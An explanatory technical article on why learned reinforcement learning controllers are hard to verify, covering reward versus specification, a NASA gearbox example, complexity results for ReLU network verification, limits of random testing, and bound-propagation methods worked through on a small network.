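# Why reinforcement learning controllers are hard to verify when observations, actions and rewards are complex

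## What has to be verified in a learned controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something. Its designers define a numerical score, the reward, instead of writing a rule for each situation. They let the program try out actions, usually in a simulator, and adjust it to choose high-scoring actions more often. Researchers have trained controllers this way for many uses, such as cars, industrial robots and electricity networks. Since a bad decision by such a controller can injure people or black out a region, someone has to verify before installation that it meets its safety requirements. How hard this is depends on what the controller can observe, what it can do and which reward it was trained with.

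### The learning loop

At each step of control, the system is in some state, which is its full condition. For a car, the state includes its position and speed, the engine, the road surface and the other road users. The controller receives an observation, which may show only part of the state. A trained rule, called the policy, turns the observation into an action. The action, together with chance, moves the system into its next state, and during training a reward function assigns a number to the step. The observation space is the set of all observations the policy can receive, and the action space is the set of all actions it can choose, either a list of options or a range of continuous values.

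The standard mathematical model of this loop is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ under action a, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever came before. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

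r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t. The discount factor sets how far ahead the sum effectively reaches. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives a rule of thumb: a factor of 1 − 1/T corresponds to a horizon of about T steps, so with steps of a tenth of a second, γ = 0.95 means about two seconds. A collision ten seconds away then enters the sum with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or roughly 0.006.

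When the states and actions are few, a computer can store the policy as a lookup table with one row per state. Most problems of interest are too large for this. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ states (Landers and Doryab, 2023, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Verification*), and the joint angles of a robot arm vary continuously. A neural network then replaces the table and computes an action for any input, including inputs that never came up in training. Under partial observation, the same input can also come from different states. In Murphy's example, an image of a door could come from many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. A policy that handles this needs some memory of earlier observations, so a verifier also has to cover the possible contents of that memory.

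### Why a reward is not a specification

A specification states precisely what the system must or must never do. For example, "engine speed never exceeds 6,000 rpm" is either true or false of a given run. A reward function gives the run a numerical score, so a policy can occasionally break the rule and still get a high average reward if its other behavior scores well enough to compensate.

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) proves that, even for a requirement as simple as "eventually reach the goal", there may be no reward for which the policy with the highest reward is always the one most likely to satisfy the specification. The counterexample has four states. From the start, one action leads to the goal with probability p and otherwise to failure. The other leads to a waiting state, from which the system moves to the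 goal with probability q at each step. If q is zero, waiting never succeeds, so a correct reward must give the direct action a higher total by some margin. If q is instead tiny but positive, and p is slightly less than 1, waiting eventually succeeds with certainty while the direct action sometimes fails, so waiting is more likely to satisfy the specification. But a discounted sum depends almost entirely on the early steps, which are nearly the same as when q was zero, so the direct action still has the higher total. The same reasoning applies to "never enter an unsafe state".

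A designer who knew p and q could tune the reward to fit them, but reinforcement learning is mostly used when nobody knows them. Another option is to average the reward over an unlimited run instead of discounting it. Alur and colleagues showed that this works for reaching a goal and for avoiding a hazard, provided the reward can depend on whether the event has already happened. It fails for requirements such as "return to the charging station infinitely often", at least if one fixed reward scheme has to serve every system. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective and finds several that can each express a task the others cannot.

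A policy trained on a discounted reward can be safe, but a high score doesn't show that it is, so its safety still has to be checked. Alur and colleagues point out that a logical specification allows this check to be independent of the training.

### Verification, validation and testing

NASA's *Systems Engineering Handbook* distinguishes verification, which shows that a product complies with each "shall" statement in its requirements, from validation, which shows that it serves its purpose in the environment where people will use it. A controller can pass verification but fail validation if its requirements leave out something that matters to its users. Both can be done by testing, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Usage varies, though. *Algorithms for Validation*, a textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, uses "validation" for much of what the reinforcement learning literature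 calls verification. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) counts both proofs and probabilistic guarantees as verification.

One crash in a test drive is enough to show that a controller is unsafe, and deliberately searching for such a failure is called falsification. Test drives without a crash are weaker evidence. If 1,000 independent runs produce no failure, the failure rate is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided the test conditions match real use. At that rate, a function that runs millions of times a day could still fail thousands of times a day.

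Proofs about a learned controller have one of two scopes. The narrower, single-decision verification, checks what the policy outputs for a set of observations. In an example from Marzari and colleagues, a robot steers by lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and can go forward, left or right. The set contains a typical reading with an obstacle straight ahead and every reading within the sensor's error of it. The policy fails if "forward" gets the top score for any reading in the set. The check needs no model of the room, but without one it cannot show whether the robot hits a wall three steps after turning left.

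Closed-loop verification covers every run that the policy and the physical system can produce together over a period of time. In the lidar example, the claim would be that a robot starting anywhere in a given area never collides with anything. Checking this requires a model of how the robot moves. Landers and Doryab explain that checking t successive decisions amounts to checking one network t times as large. Only three entries in Marzari and colleagues' table of verification tools deal with more than one decision.

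A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns an answer of safe or unsafe. Many methods give up completeness to gain speed. They compute an over-approximation of the reachable set (all states the system can get into from its starting states), which contains every reachable state but may also contain states the system cannot reach. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, the system is safe. Otherwise the method has no answer, because the system may not be able to reach the unsafe states.

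Interval arithmetic can produce bounds that are too loose to prove a true property. For x between 0 and 1, the value of x − x is always 0, but interval arithmetic tracks only lower and upper bounds, so it subtracts [0, 1] from [0, 1] and returns [−1, 1]. This range is enough to prove that the result stays below 2, but not that it stays below 0.5.

### The NASA gearbox

In *Challenges in the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a NASA technical memorandum, Van Wesel and Goodloe (2017) wrote that they knew of little work on formal methods for machine learning and called the area mostly unexplored. They described a toy system, the software of an automatic gearbox that learns when to shift, and proposed a check for each of its requirements. The tools have advanced since then, but the example is still useful because it is small enough that its parts can be counted.

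The gearbox's state consists of the car's speed, rounded, the engine speed divided by 500 and rounded, and the gear. The controller can shift up, shift down or stay in the current gear. It uses Q-learning, which stores an estimate of the total future reward for each pair of state and action. The controller usually takes the action with the highest estimate but, with a small probability ε, takes a random one. It receives a large reward on reaching 30 m/s, divided by the time taken, and small rewards along the way for the car's current speed. It receives a large penalty if the car has not reached 30 m/s after 40 seconds, and another for any action that would break the gearbox, such as a downshift at high engine speed.

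The memorandum sets no top speed. With speeds from 0 to 30 m/s there are 31 values; engine speeds from 1,000 to 6,000 rpm, the range the engine can handle, give 11; and there are five gears. That makes 31 × 11 × 5 = 1,705 states and, with three actions, 5,115 state-action pairs. Many of them cannot occur in a real car, which does not do 30 m/s in first gear at 1,000 rpm. The requirements are, in short:

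- R1: no shift down in first gear.
- R2: no shift up in fifth gear.
- R3: the controller does not cause the engine to exceed 6,000 rpm.
- R4: it does not cause the engine to fall below 1,000 rpm, except in first gear.
- R5: no two shifts immediately in a row.
- R6: no shifting "too quickly".
- R7: the learning converges.
- R8: the rate of convergence has a bound.

Most of the reward concerns acceleration. The penalty for breaking the gearbox relates to R3 and perhaps to R1 and R2, but no term relates to R5 or R6.

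A program can verify R1 and R2 by checking every state they apply to. Of the 1,705 states, 341 are in first gear and 341 in fifth. The program looks up the policy's action in each of these 682 states and reports any illegal shift. This check is sound and complete and requires no knowledge of engines, but it assumes that the policy always takes its top-rated action. If the controller instead chose at random among the three actions with probability ε = 0.1, it would still try to shift down in about one in thirty of its decisions in first gear. For a controller that keeps learning in use, van Wesel and Goodloe therefore suggested a separate component, now known as a safety layer or shield, that intercepts illegal actions and forces a new choice.

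R3 and R4 concern what happens after an action, which the table of states and actions does not record. Suppose that at a given road speed the engine turns 1.45 times as fast in second gear as in third. A downshift at 4,050 rpm then raises the engine speed to about 5,870 rpm, and a downshift at 4,200 rpm raises it to 6,090 rpm, which is over the limit. Rounding can put both cases in the same state, so the controller cannot tell them apart. The memorandum also allows a sensor error of 5%, so a true 6,000 rpm may read as 5,700. The state also leaves out the slope of the road and the position of the accelerator, both of which affect engine speed.

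The verifier needs a model of the car, with probabilities for the possible outcomes. Van Wesel and Goodloe proposed learning such a model alongside the policy and relaxing the requirement, for instance to a probability of at most 10⁻⁵ that the engine exceeds 6,000 rpm. The requirement must also specify whether that probability is per decision or over some period of time. At ten decisions a second, 10⁻⁵ per decision would allow about one violation every three hours of driving. The bound applies to the model, so the proof does not cover a real car that behaves differently. This difference is known as the simulation gap. The memorandum lists its assumptions, including slopes of no more than 20%, forward motion only and sensors that do not fail.

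R5 is precise: up-up, down-down, up-down and down-up are illegal sequences. But listing the policy's action in every state can't verify R5, because the state doesn't record the previous action. Van Wesel and Goodloe would monitor the sequence while the car drives. One could also add the last action to the state and retrain. This single requirement about history would then triple the number of states to 5,115 and the number of state-action pairs to 15,345, but R5 could again be checked by lookup: in each of the 3,410 states that follow a shift, the policy must choose "stay".

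R6 cannot be true or false of a run until someone defines "too quickly" with a number. The memorandum calls this number η and bans any two shifts with fewer than η steps of "stay" between them. With η = 1, this is the same as R5. A program can still check the rule for larger values, but it cannot check whether η is the right number. Drivers might find three steps jerky on a level road and ten steps alarmingly slow when overtaking. A large η can also contradict R3 if the engine speeds up towards 6,000 rpm soon after a shift and only another shift would slow it down. Anderson, Pezzè and Young, in lecture slides on software testing, describe some specifications as unverifiable but validatable. R6 in its original wording fits this description, because a person at the wheel can judge whether the gears shift too quickly.

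R7 and R8 concern the learning algorithm, and verifying them shows little about the gearbox. Q-learning with a table converges in theory, but Murphy notes that it may diverge when an approximation such as a neural network replaces the table. The guarantee is therefore lost when the table is too big to use. Even when Q-learning converges, it converges towards high reward, which doesn't establish R1 to R6. For R8, some algorithms for discounted rewards have a bound on how often the policy falls short during learning, computed from the numbers of states and actions. Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm has such a bound for safety specifications.

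### Cars, robots and grids by comparison

Current driving research includes action sets as simple as the gearbox's, but also observations with vastly more possible values. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) includes policies with only twelve actions, each combining one of four values of forward jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) with one of three values of sideways jerk. *Pictura* (2026) trains its policy directly on simulated camera images. Even a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades, far cruder than anything a car would use, has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible values.

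Rewards have also become more complex. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* uses a reward that adds up around ten weighted terms, for collisions, red lights, speeding, progress, comfort and more. It draws the weights at random for each simulated vehicle and gives them to the policy as an additional observation. *TerraTransfer++* (2026) does the same, with a collision weight between 0 and 3. One network therefore learns many driving behaviors, some of them with almost no penalty for collisions, and a proof for one setting of the weights does not cover the others.

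Other reward terms do not correspond to any traffic rule. *Argus* (2026) trains partly in scenes reconstructed from recorded drives, and the reconstruction gets worse away from the recorded path. Its reward therefore subtracts points when the car strays more than 2 metres from that path, and at 4 metres the drive ends with a penalty of 3.

| Controller | Typical observation | Typical action | Typical reward |
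|---|---|---|---|
| Gearbox | Speed, engine speed and gear (1,705 combinations) | Shift up, shift down, stay | Quick acceleration, with penalties for slowness and gearbox damage |
| Car | Camera images, or positions of nearby lanes, vehicles and signals | Changes in acceleration and steering | Weighted sum of safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort |
| Factory robot | Joint angles and speeds, often with camera images or contact forces | Continuous joint movements or forces | Closeness to the goal and task success, with penalties for rough motion |
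| Power grid | Line loads, generator output, demand, switch positions | Switching lines, reconnecting equipment in substations, adjusting generators | Lines within their limits and supply maintained, less operating cost |

Each sector differs from the gearbox in its own way. A robot arm with continuous actions has inputs and outputs that can't be listed and checked one by one. On a grid, each action is discrete, but the number of combinations grows exponentially, so twenty switches with two positions each allow 1,048,576 settings. With cameras, even writing down the requirement is difficult. R1 takes one line because "first gear" is a single number in the gearbox's state, but "a pedestrian ahead" describes the street, and nobody has a formula that identifies exactly the images that show one.

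## What theory says about size

A verifier can handle a huge observation space if it can rule out many observations at once. For example, the formula 3x + 2 has infinitely many inputs between 0 and 1, but it is largest at x = 1, so evaluating it there shows that it never exceeds 5 in that range. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem requires, shows when no general method can rule out cases this way quickly.

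### Counting cells and sequences

Suppose a controller has 41 sensor readings and a program rounds each to one of ten values. This divides the possible readings into 10⁴¹ cells. Checking them all at a billion cells a second would take about 3 × 10²⁴ years and still wouldn't be a proof, because the policy may act differently at two points in the same cell.

The number of possible action sequences also grows exponentially with time. With three actions, there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, sequences of 20 steps and about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ sequences of 40 steps. These include every sequence a controller could produce, but verification concerns one trained policy. If that policy always takes its top-rated action and the environment has no randomness, each starting state leads to exactly one sequence, and a 20-step sequence takes only 20 steps to simulate.

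When a verifier follows a set of starting states instead of a single one, the set may come to straddle a decision boundary, where the policy's top-rated action changes. Part of the set then turns left and part turns right, and the verifier has to follow both branches. It ends up with 32 branches if every part splits in two at 5 of the 20 steps, and 1,048,576 if every part splits at all 20.

In an uncertain environment, even a single starting state can lead to several possible futures. For example, another driver may or may not brake. Bacci (2021), in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied controllers whose actuators sometimes fail to carry out an action. Listing every possible state to three decimal places became impractical after six time steps, with computing times of more than five hours. Bacci instead grouped states into regions and split a region only where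 the policy's action was still undecided.

### Finding one unsafe input

Many policies are networks of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. Each unit adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get z, then outputs max(0, z). It is active if z is positive and inactive otherwise. Once a verifier fixes which units are active, the network reduces to a linear formula. Linear programming, a fast standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can then determine whether an unsafe output is possible. But n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive states. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that going through these cases quickly becomes a bottleneck as n grows. The networks for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, have 300 units each, so each network has up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

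The general verification problem for a ReLU network is to decide whether any input in a given set produces an unsafe output, where linear inequalities describe both the input set and the unsafe outputs. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued in *Reluplex* that this problem is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP also translates into it. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give fast algorithms for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

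The proof starts from 3-SAT, a logic puzzle already known to be NP-complete. The puzzle is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the task is to choose true or false for each letter so that every clause holds. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. For each clause, a network can compute

1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

where a, b and c are the values of the clause's three parts. The result is 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all clauses, and the specification declares the output unsafe if it equals the number of clauses. An unsafe input then exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution, so a verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would also solve 3-SAT fast.

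A real network's inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the original proof by Katz and colleagues added units meant to exclude every input not close to 0 or 1. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) showed that these units also let through values in between, such as 0.4. It replaced them with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only if x is exactly 0 or 1, and filled a gap in the argument that the problem belongs to NP. The theorem still holds, and the paper also proved that the problem remains just as hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

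Strictly, the theorem is about finding a violation. An input that produces an unsafe output is a short proof that a network is unsafe, since anyone can check it by running the network. Nobody knows of a similarly short kind of proof that works for every safe network.

The theorem covers a single decision, computed in exact arithmetic, with no model of the environment. It also covers all ReLU networks, including ones built by hand to encode a puzzle. If no fast algorithm exists for NP-complete problems, every verifier will be slow on some networks as they get larger. A particular network may still be easy to verify. For example, if no unit can switch between active and inactive within the given set of inputs, the network is linear there and one linear program is enough to check it.

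Katz and colleagues' experiments illustrate the difference. Their algorithm, Reluplex, solves the linear part of the problem first and splits a unit into its two cases only when it has to. On the ACAS Xu networks, the depth of nested splits always stayed well below 300. Difficulty also varied greatly within one network. Katz and colleagues tested whether the network's advice stays the same for all inputs within a distance δ of a given point. At one point, the proof took 6 seconds for δ = 0.01 and 14,560 seconds (about four hours) for δ = 0.1.

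### Counting all unsafe inputs

One unsafe input shows that a policy can fail, but not how often. In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) asked how many inputs in a given set are unsafe. They assumed that inputs have a limited number of decimal places, since otherwise the count could be infinite. They proved that the counting problem is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle. The proof matches each solution of the puzzle with one unsafe input. Listing all the unsafe inputs is at least as hard, because anyone with the list could count them.

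One exact algorithm cuts the input space in half repeatedly until each piece is entirely safe or entirely unsafe. On networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took three to four hours on a desktop computer. With five inputs, it had not finished after 24 hours.

They also devised a randomized method that gives a range instead of an exact count. It repeatedly cuts the input space in two and keeps one part at random, until the remaining part is small enough for an exact count. It then scales the result up to the whole space and multiplies it by 2^(−β), where β is a small positive number, so the estimate is on average 2^(−β) times the true share of unsafe inputs. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can exceed its average by a given factor, the probability that the estimate is above the true share is at most 2^(−β). With β = 0.02, that bound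 is about 99%, so a single estimate is almost worthless as a lower limit. The method therefore uses the lowest of 350 estimates, which is too high only if all 350 are, and the probability of that is at most 2⁻⁷, or less than 1%. Repeating the procedure for the safe inputs gives an upper limit.

Bounding the share of the input space where the network fails took about two hours for one of the five-input networks and gave a range of 48.6% to 52.2%. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, it took four hours and gave 2.35% to 5.22%. These shares equal the probability of failure only if every input is equally likely, which is rarely true of a controller in use.

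### Runs without a time limit

Closed-loop verification often models the physical system as a hybrid automaton, which combines a finite set of modes with quantities that change continuously. *What's Decidable about Hybrid Automata?* (Henzinger, Kopke and colleagues, 1998) gives the example of a tank in which the water rises at 1 to 3 centimetres a second in one valve position and falls at 2 to 4 in the other. A verifier has to determine whether a system like this can ever reach an unsafe state, such as an overflow.

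This problem is undecidable for hybrid automata in general, meaning that no algorithm gives a correct answer in finite time for every case. Henzinger and colleagues showed that an algorithm does exist if each quantity changes at a rate within set limits, the system resets a quantity whenever its limits change, and the system never compares quantities that have different limits. But the problem is already undecidable for a system of ordinary clocks plus one stopwatch, a clock that can pause and keep its value.

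Verifying a neural network controller can be undecidable even when the physics is simple. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) built ReLU networks with three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers. The "physical system" takes the network's output as its next state, and there is only one starting state. The three numbers stand for the current line of a computer program and the values of two counters, and each pass through the network carries out one line. Machines with two counters can run any computation, given enough time. Deciding whether the system ever reaches a certain state therefore means deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

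This proof requires unlimited steps and unbounded counters, but a real controller has finite memory, and a specification can set a time limit. If the physical model is also piecewise linear, a verifier can chain the decisions into one large network, and the problem is decidable again, though still hard. But *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) reports that if the physical system is nonlinear, the problem is undecidable even over a fixed period, whatever the controller. The paper therefore computes an over-approximation of the reachable states.

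Undecidability is also a property of the whole class of problems, so a particular controller may still have a simple proof that it is safe for unlimited time. One such proof uses a set of safe states that the system never leaves once inside. Bacci used such sets to verify some trained controllers.

### Whether the difficulties compound

The difficulties may compound. A verifier would have to cover every observation, follow every sequence of actions that can result, and judge each sequence by a requirement that may depend on what happened earlier. If these contribute N, B and M cases, the total is N × B × M, so if each grows tenfold, the work grows a thousandfold. Each step of this argument holds only under certain conditions.

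More observations make a single decision harder to verify in the worst case. In a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and at most n units per hidden layer, the number of regions on which the network is linear can grow like n^((ℓ−1)d). In *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved that no algorithm can do essentially better in the worst case than going through these regions one by one, assuming the exponential time hypothesis (a common conjecture that 3-SAT takes exponential time).

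But the number of regions grows with the number of inputs, d, only up to a limit. A single hidden layer of 50 ReLUs divides the input space into at most 1,276 regions with two inputs, about 2.4 million with five and about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ with 41. Further inputs add almost no regions, because 50 units have only 2⁵⁰ (also about 1.1 × 10¹⁵) combinations of active and inactive. Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem can be solved in polynomial time if the number of ReLUs is bounded, however many inputs there are. A camera makes verification harder mainly because a policy needs a large network to use the images.

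The difficulty of verification also depends on the network's architecture. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (Ferlez and Shoukry, 2022) shows how to compute the exact set of states that a linear system can reach in one step when a specially structured ReLU network controls it. The computation takes time polynomial in the number of units. A related algorithm by Ferlez and Shoukry was up to 5,000 times as fast as a leading general tool on the same problems.

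A larger action space adds little to the work of verifying one decision if the actions form a short list. In the lidar example, stating that "forward" gets the top score takes only one inequality for each other action. The twenty grid switches have over a million combinations, so a network that scores each combination needs over a million outputs, but a network with one output per switch needs only twenty. Actions matter more over many steps, because a set of states can split at every decision boundary it straddles. Continuous actions such as steering angles usually don't split the set, but they can spread it out, because a range of observations leads to a range of angles, which leads to a wider range of positions.

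Requirements about the past enlarge the system the verifier has to check, but often by less than one would expect. Suppose the gearbox must wait at least ten steps between shifts. Adding the last ten actions to its state would multiply the 1,705 states by 3¹⁰ = 59,049, giving about 100 million. But the rule depends only on the number of steps since the last shift, up to ten, so a counter with 11 values is enough and gives only 18,755 states. More complicated requirements can enlarge the system far more. Marzari and colleagues warn in their survey that when requirements are written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, the combined model can be exponentially larger than the original.

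Whether a verifier must check combinations of cases also depends on the requirement. For example, two robots might have 1,000 possible positions each. If each robot must stay out of a fixed area and neither reacts to the other, a verifier can check them separately, with 2,000 positions in all. If they must not collide, it may have to consider all 1,000,000 pairs of positions. The question of when checking each controller separately is enough to guarantee a team's safety is open, according to Marzari and colleagues.

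The reward does not appear in any of the hardness theorems. After training, a verifier examines the policy and the specification, so a policy trained on a reward with ten terms is not necessarily harder to verify than one trained on a reward with a single term. The reward directly affects the size of the problem if the policy receives the reward weights as extra observations, as in the self-play driving research. Ten weights with ten possible values each would multiply the number of cells by 10¹⁰. Otherwise the reward affects size indirectly, for instance if learning a complicated behavior takes a larger network.

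### Random sampling and its limits

There is a strong objection to all of this: random testing does not depend on dimension. Suppose that a run of the controller fails with a probability of at least p. One run then succeeds with a probability of at most 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with a probability of at most

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ e^(−pn)

A controller that fails with probability p or more on each run passes n independent runs with probability at most e^(−pn), which equals 0.05 when pn = ln 20, or about 3. So after about 3/p independent runs without a failure, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below p. This confidence describes the test, which a controller that fails with probability p or more would pass at most 5% of the time.

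The number of sensors, actions or layers does not appear in this derivation. Showing that the failure probability is below 0.001 takes about 3,000 runs for either the gearbox or a car with cameras, although each run of the car takes more resources. Sampling can also map out unsafe inputs quickly. In a comparison from Marzari and colleagues' survey, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to find all the unsafe inputs on a collision avoidance benchmark, while a sampling method covered 90.5% of them in 0.3 seconds, with an error of 0.06%.

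Sampling takes much less computation than proof because it shows only that a failure is rare, whereas a proof shows that it never happens in the model. Showing that failures are rare is often enough, but verification becomes hard again when they have to be extremely rare, when nobody knows the conditions of use, or when the policy changes.

If the target is less than one failure in a billion hours, the controller has to run for three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. A thousand simulators, each running a thousand times faster than real time, could do this in 125 days, but the result would hold only for the simulator. If one run fails, the tester needs about 4.7/p runs instead of 3/p. The limit of 10⁻⁵ per decision proposed for the gearbox would require 300,000 decisions, which a car making ten a second completes in about eight hours. But the trials also have to be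 independent, and if the car spends those hours on a motorway, most of its decisions are nearly identical and do not count as separate trials.

The probability p also depends on the conditions of the test. Suppose a car fails in 2% of drives in heavy rain and never otherwise. If 1% of the test drives are in heavy rain, the measured failure rate will be around 0.02%. In a city where it rains heavily on 10% of drives, the true rate is 0.2%. If no situation is more than c times as likely in use as in testing, the failure probability in use is at most c times that in testing, so 3c/p runs are enough.

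The value of c is usually unknown, and it can grow exponentially with the number of sensor readings. Suppose a controller has 41 independent readings and, for each one, some values are 1.2 times as likely in use as in the test. A combination of such values is up to 1.2⁴¹, or about 1,760, times as likely. To guarantee a failure probability below 0.001 in use, the tester would need about 5.3 million runs instead of 3,000.

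Methods that derive guarantees from sampled runs must assume something about the conditions in which the controller will be used. Prashant and Easwaran (2026), in *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, estimate from sampled runs which states are safe, without a model of the physics. They assume that runs sampled during training are representative of runs in use, and call this assumption trivial. For a car or a power grid, this assumption is often the hardest part to justify. Recordings of human drivers do not justify it, because the policy's own actions determine which situations it gets into.

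The bound of 3/p applies to one fixed policy. Retraining changes the network's weights, and the new policy may fail where the old one did not, so the count of failure-free runs restarts at zero. A proof also has to be redone, but that takes only computing time, whereas physical trials also require drivers, robots and months of testing. Choosing among several versions weakens the evidence further. Suppose that a team tests 20 versions independently, each with a failure probability of exactly p, and installs one that completes 3/p runs without a failure. Each version has a 5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To reduce this to 5%, the team has to run about twice as many tests on each version, or 6/p.

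## Proofs about a single decision

To verify a single decision, an engineer specifies a region of observations and the outputs that would be unsafe. A program called a verifier then either finds a counterexample, which is an observation in the region that leads to an unsafe output, or proves that there is none.

In *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Amir, Schapira and Katz (2021) asked such questions about Aurora, a policy that controls how fast a computer sends data over the internet. At each step, Aurora raises, lowers or keeps the sending rate. It should never lower the rate when the connection is excellent. The region therefore contains every observation with no lost packets and delays close to the minimum, and the unsafe outputs are those that lower the rate. This requirement is easy to write down because Aurora's inputs are statistics about packets and delays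 rather than raw pixels.

### Exact answers by cases

The methods are easiest to follow on a network small enough to check by hand. Suppose a policy sets the speed of a warehouse vehicle from two sensor readings, x₁ and x₂, each scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The network has two ReLUs, and its output is a speed in metres per second:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

speed = h₁ + h₂

The specification is that the speed never exceeds 2.8 m/s, about 10 km/h.

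Each unit is either active or inactive, so there are four cases. If both are inactive, the speed is 0. If only the first is active, the speed is x₁ + x₂. If only the second is active, it is x₁ − x₂. If both are active, x₂ cancels and the speed is 2x₁. The speed is at most 2 in every case, so the top speed is exactly 2 m/s and the policy meets the specification.

Larger networks have too many cases to list. A common exact method, mixed-integer programming, gives each unit a variable b that must be 0 or 1. If z is the unit's input and lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, four inequalities describe its output h exactly:

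h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·b, h ≤ z − l(1 − b)

Setting b = 1 forces h = z, and setting b = 0 forces h = 0. The solver can often rule out many combinations of zeros and ones at once, but the hardness results mean nobody can count on this for every network.

### Bounds instead of cases

The alternative that needs the least computation is interval arithmetic. In the vehicle's network, x₁ + x₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The same is true of h₂, so the speed lies between 0 and 4. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the limit of 2.8. It is loose because h₁ and h₂ can't both reach 2 at once, since h₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and h₂ only when x₂ = −1.

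Linear bound propagation keeps track of this by bounding each unit with a formula in its inputs. For z between l and u, the graph of max(0, z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

Here l = −2 and u = 2, so h₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding the two gives speed ≤ x₁ + 2, because x₂ cancels as it should. The bound is now 3, which is better but still above 2.8. (A mixed-integer solver gets the same line if it lets b take any value between 0 and 1.)

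If a unit's output enters the next layer with a negative weight, the verifier needs a lower bound on the unit instead. Su and Zhao (2024), in *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control*, explain how a widely used family of methods chooses one. The bound h ≥ αz holds for any α between 0 and 1, so a poor choice of α can make it loose but not wrong. CROWN sets α by a simple rule and works backward from the output to the inputs. Its successor, α-CROWN, adjusts α step by step to get the tightest result.

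In a deep network, each unit's l and u come from bounds on earlier layers, so loose bounds in those layers make the lines in later layers looser too.

### Splitting the region

If the bounds are too loose, the verifier can cut the region into pieces and bound each piece separately. Take the half of the vehicle's observations where x₂ lies between 0 and 1. There, x₁ + x₂ lies between −1 and 2, and x₁ − x₂ lies between −2 and 1. The lines become

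h₁ ≤ 2(x₁ + x₂ + 1)/3

h₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3

and their sum is x₁ + x₂/3 + 4/3, which is at most 8/3, or about 2.67. The other half is a mirror image with the same bound. Every observation lies in one of the halves, so the speed never exceeds 2.67 m/s, and the specification is proved.

| Method | Proved limit on speed (m/s) |
|---|---|
| Intervals, whole region | 4 |
| Linear bounds, whole region | 3 |
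| Intervals, two halves | 3 |
| Linear bounds, two halves | 2.67 |
| Linear bounds, four quarters | 2.5 |
| All four cases | 2 (exact) |

Branch-and-bound automates this. It computes a bound over the region, splits the region if the result is inconclusive, and repeats the process on the pieces that are still undecided. How much splitting it needs depends on the margin the specification leaves. In a square piece of width w at the corner where x₁ = x₂ = 1, the linear bound is 2 + w/2, so proving a limit of 2.1 m/s requires a piece no wider than 0.2 there. If the limit were exactly 2 m/s, splitting the observation region would never finish, because the piece at the corner always has a bound slightly above 2.

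Splitting on the units avoids this problem. The verifier considers each unit's active and inactive cases separately, which for the two units gives the four exact cases again. β-CROWN adds this splitting to linear bounds, which makes it complete for ReLU networks. Splitting on units also scales better with the number of inputs than splitting on the inputs themselves. Halving each of five inputs gives 32 pieces, but halving each of the 3,072 inputs of a small color image would give about 10⁹²⁵.

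### Safe, unsafe or undecided

Bounds on the output over-approximate the set of outputs the policy can produce in a region. If they contain no unsafe output, the policy is safe throughout the region. If they contain only unsafe outputs, every observation in the region leads to a violation. If they contain both safe and unsafe outputs, we cannot yet draw either conclusion.

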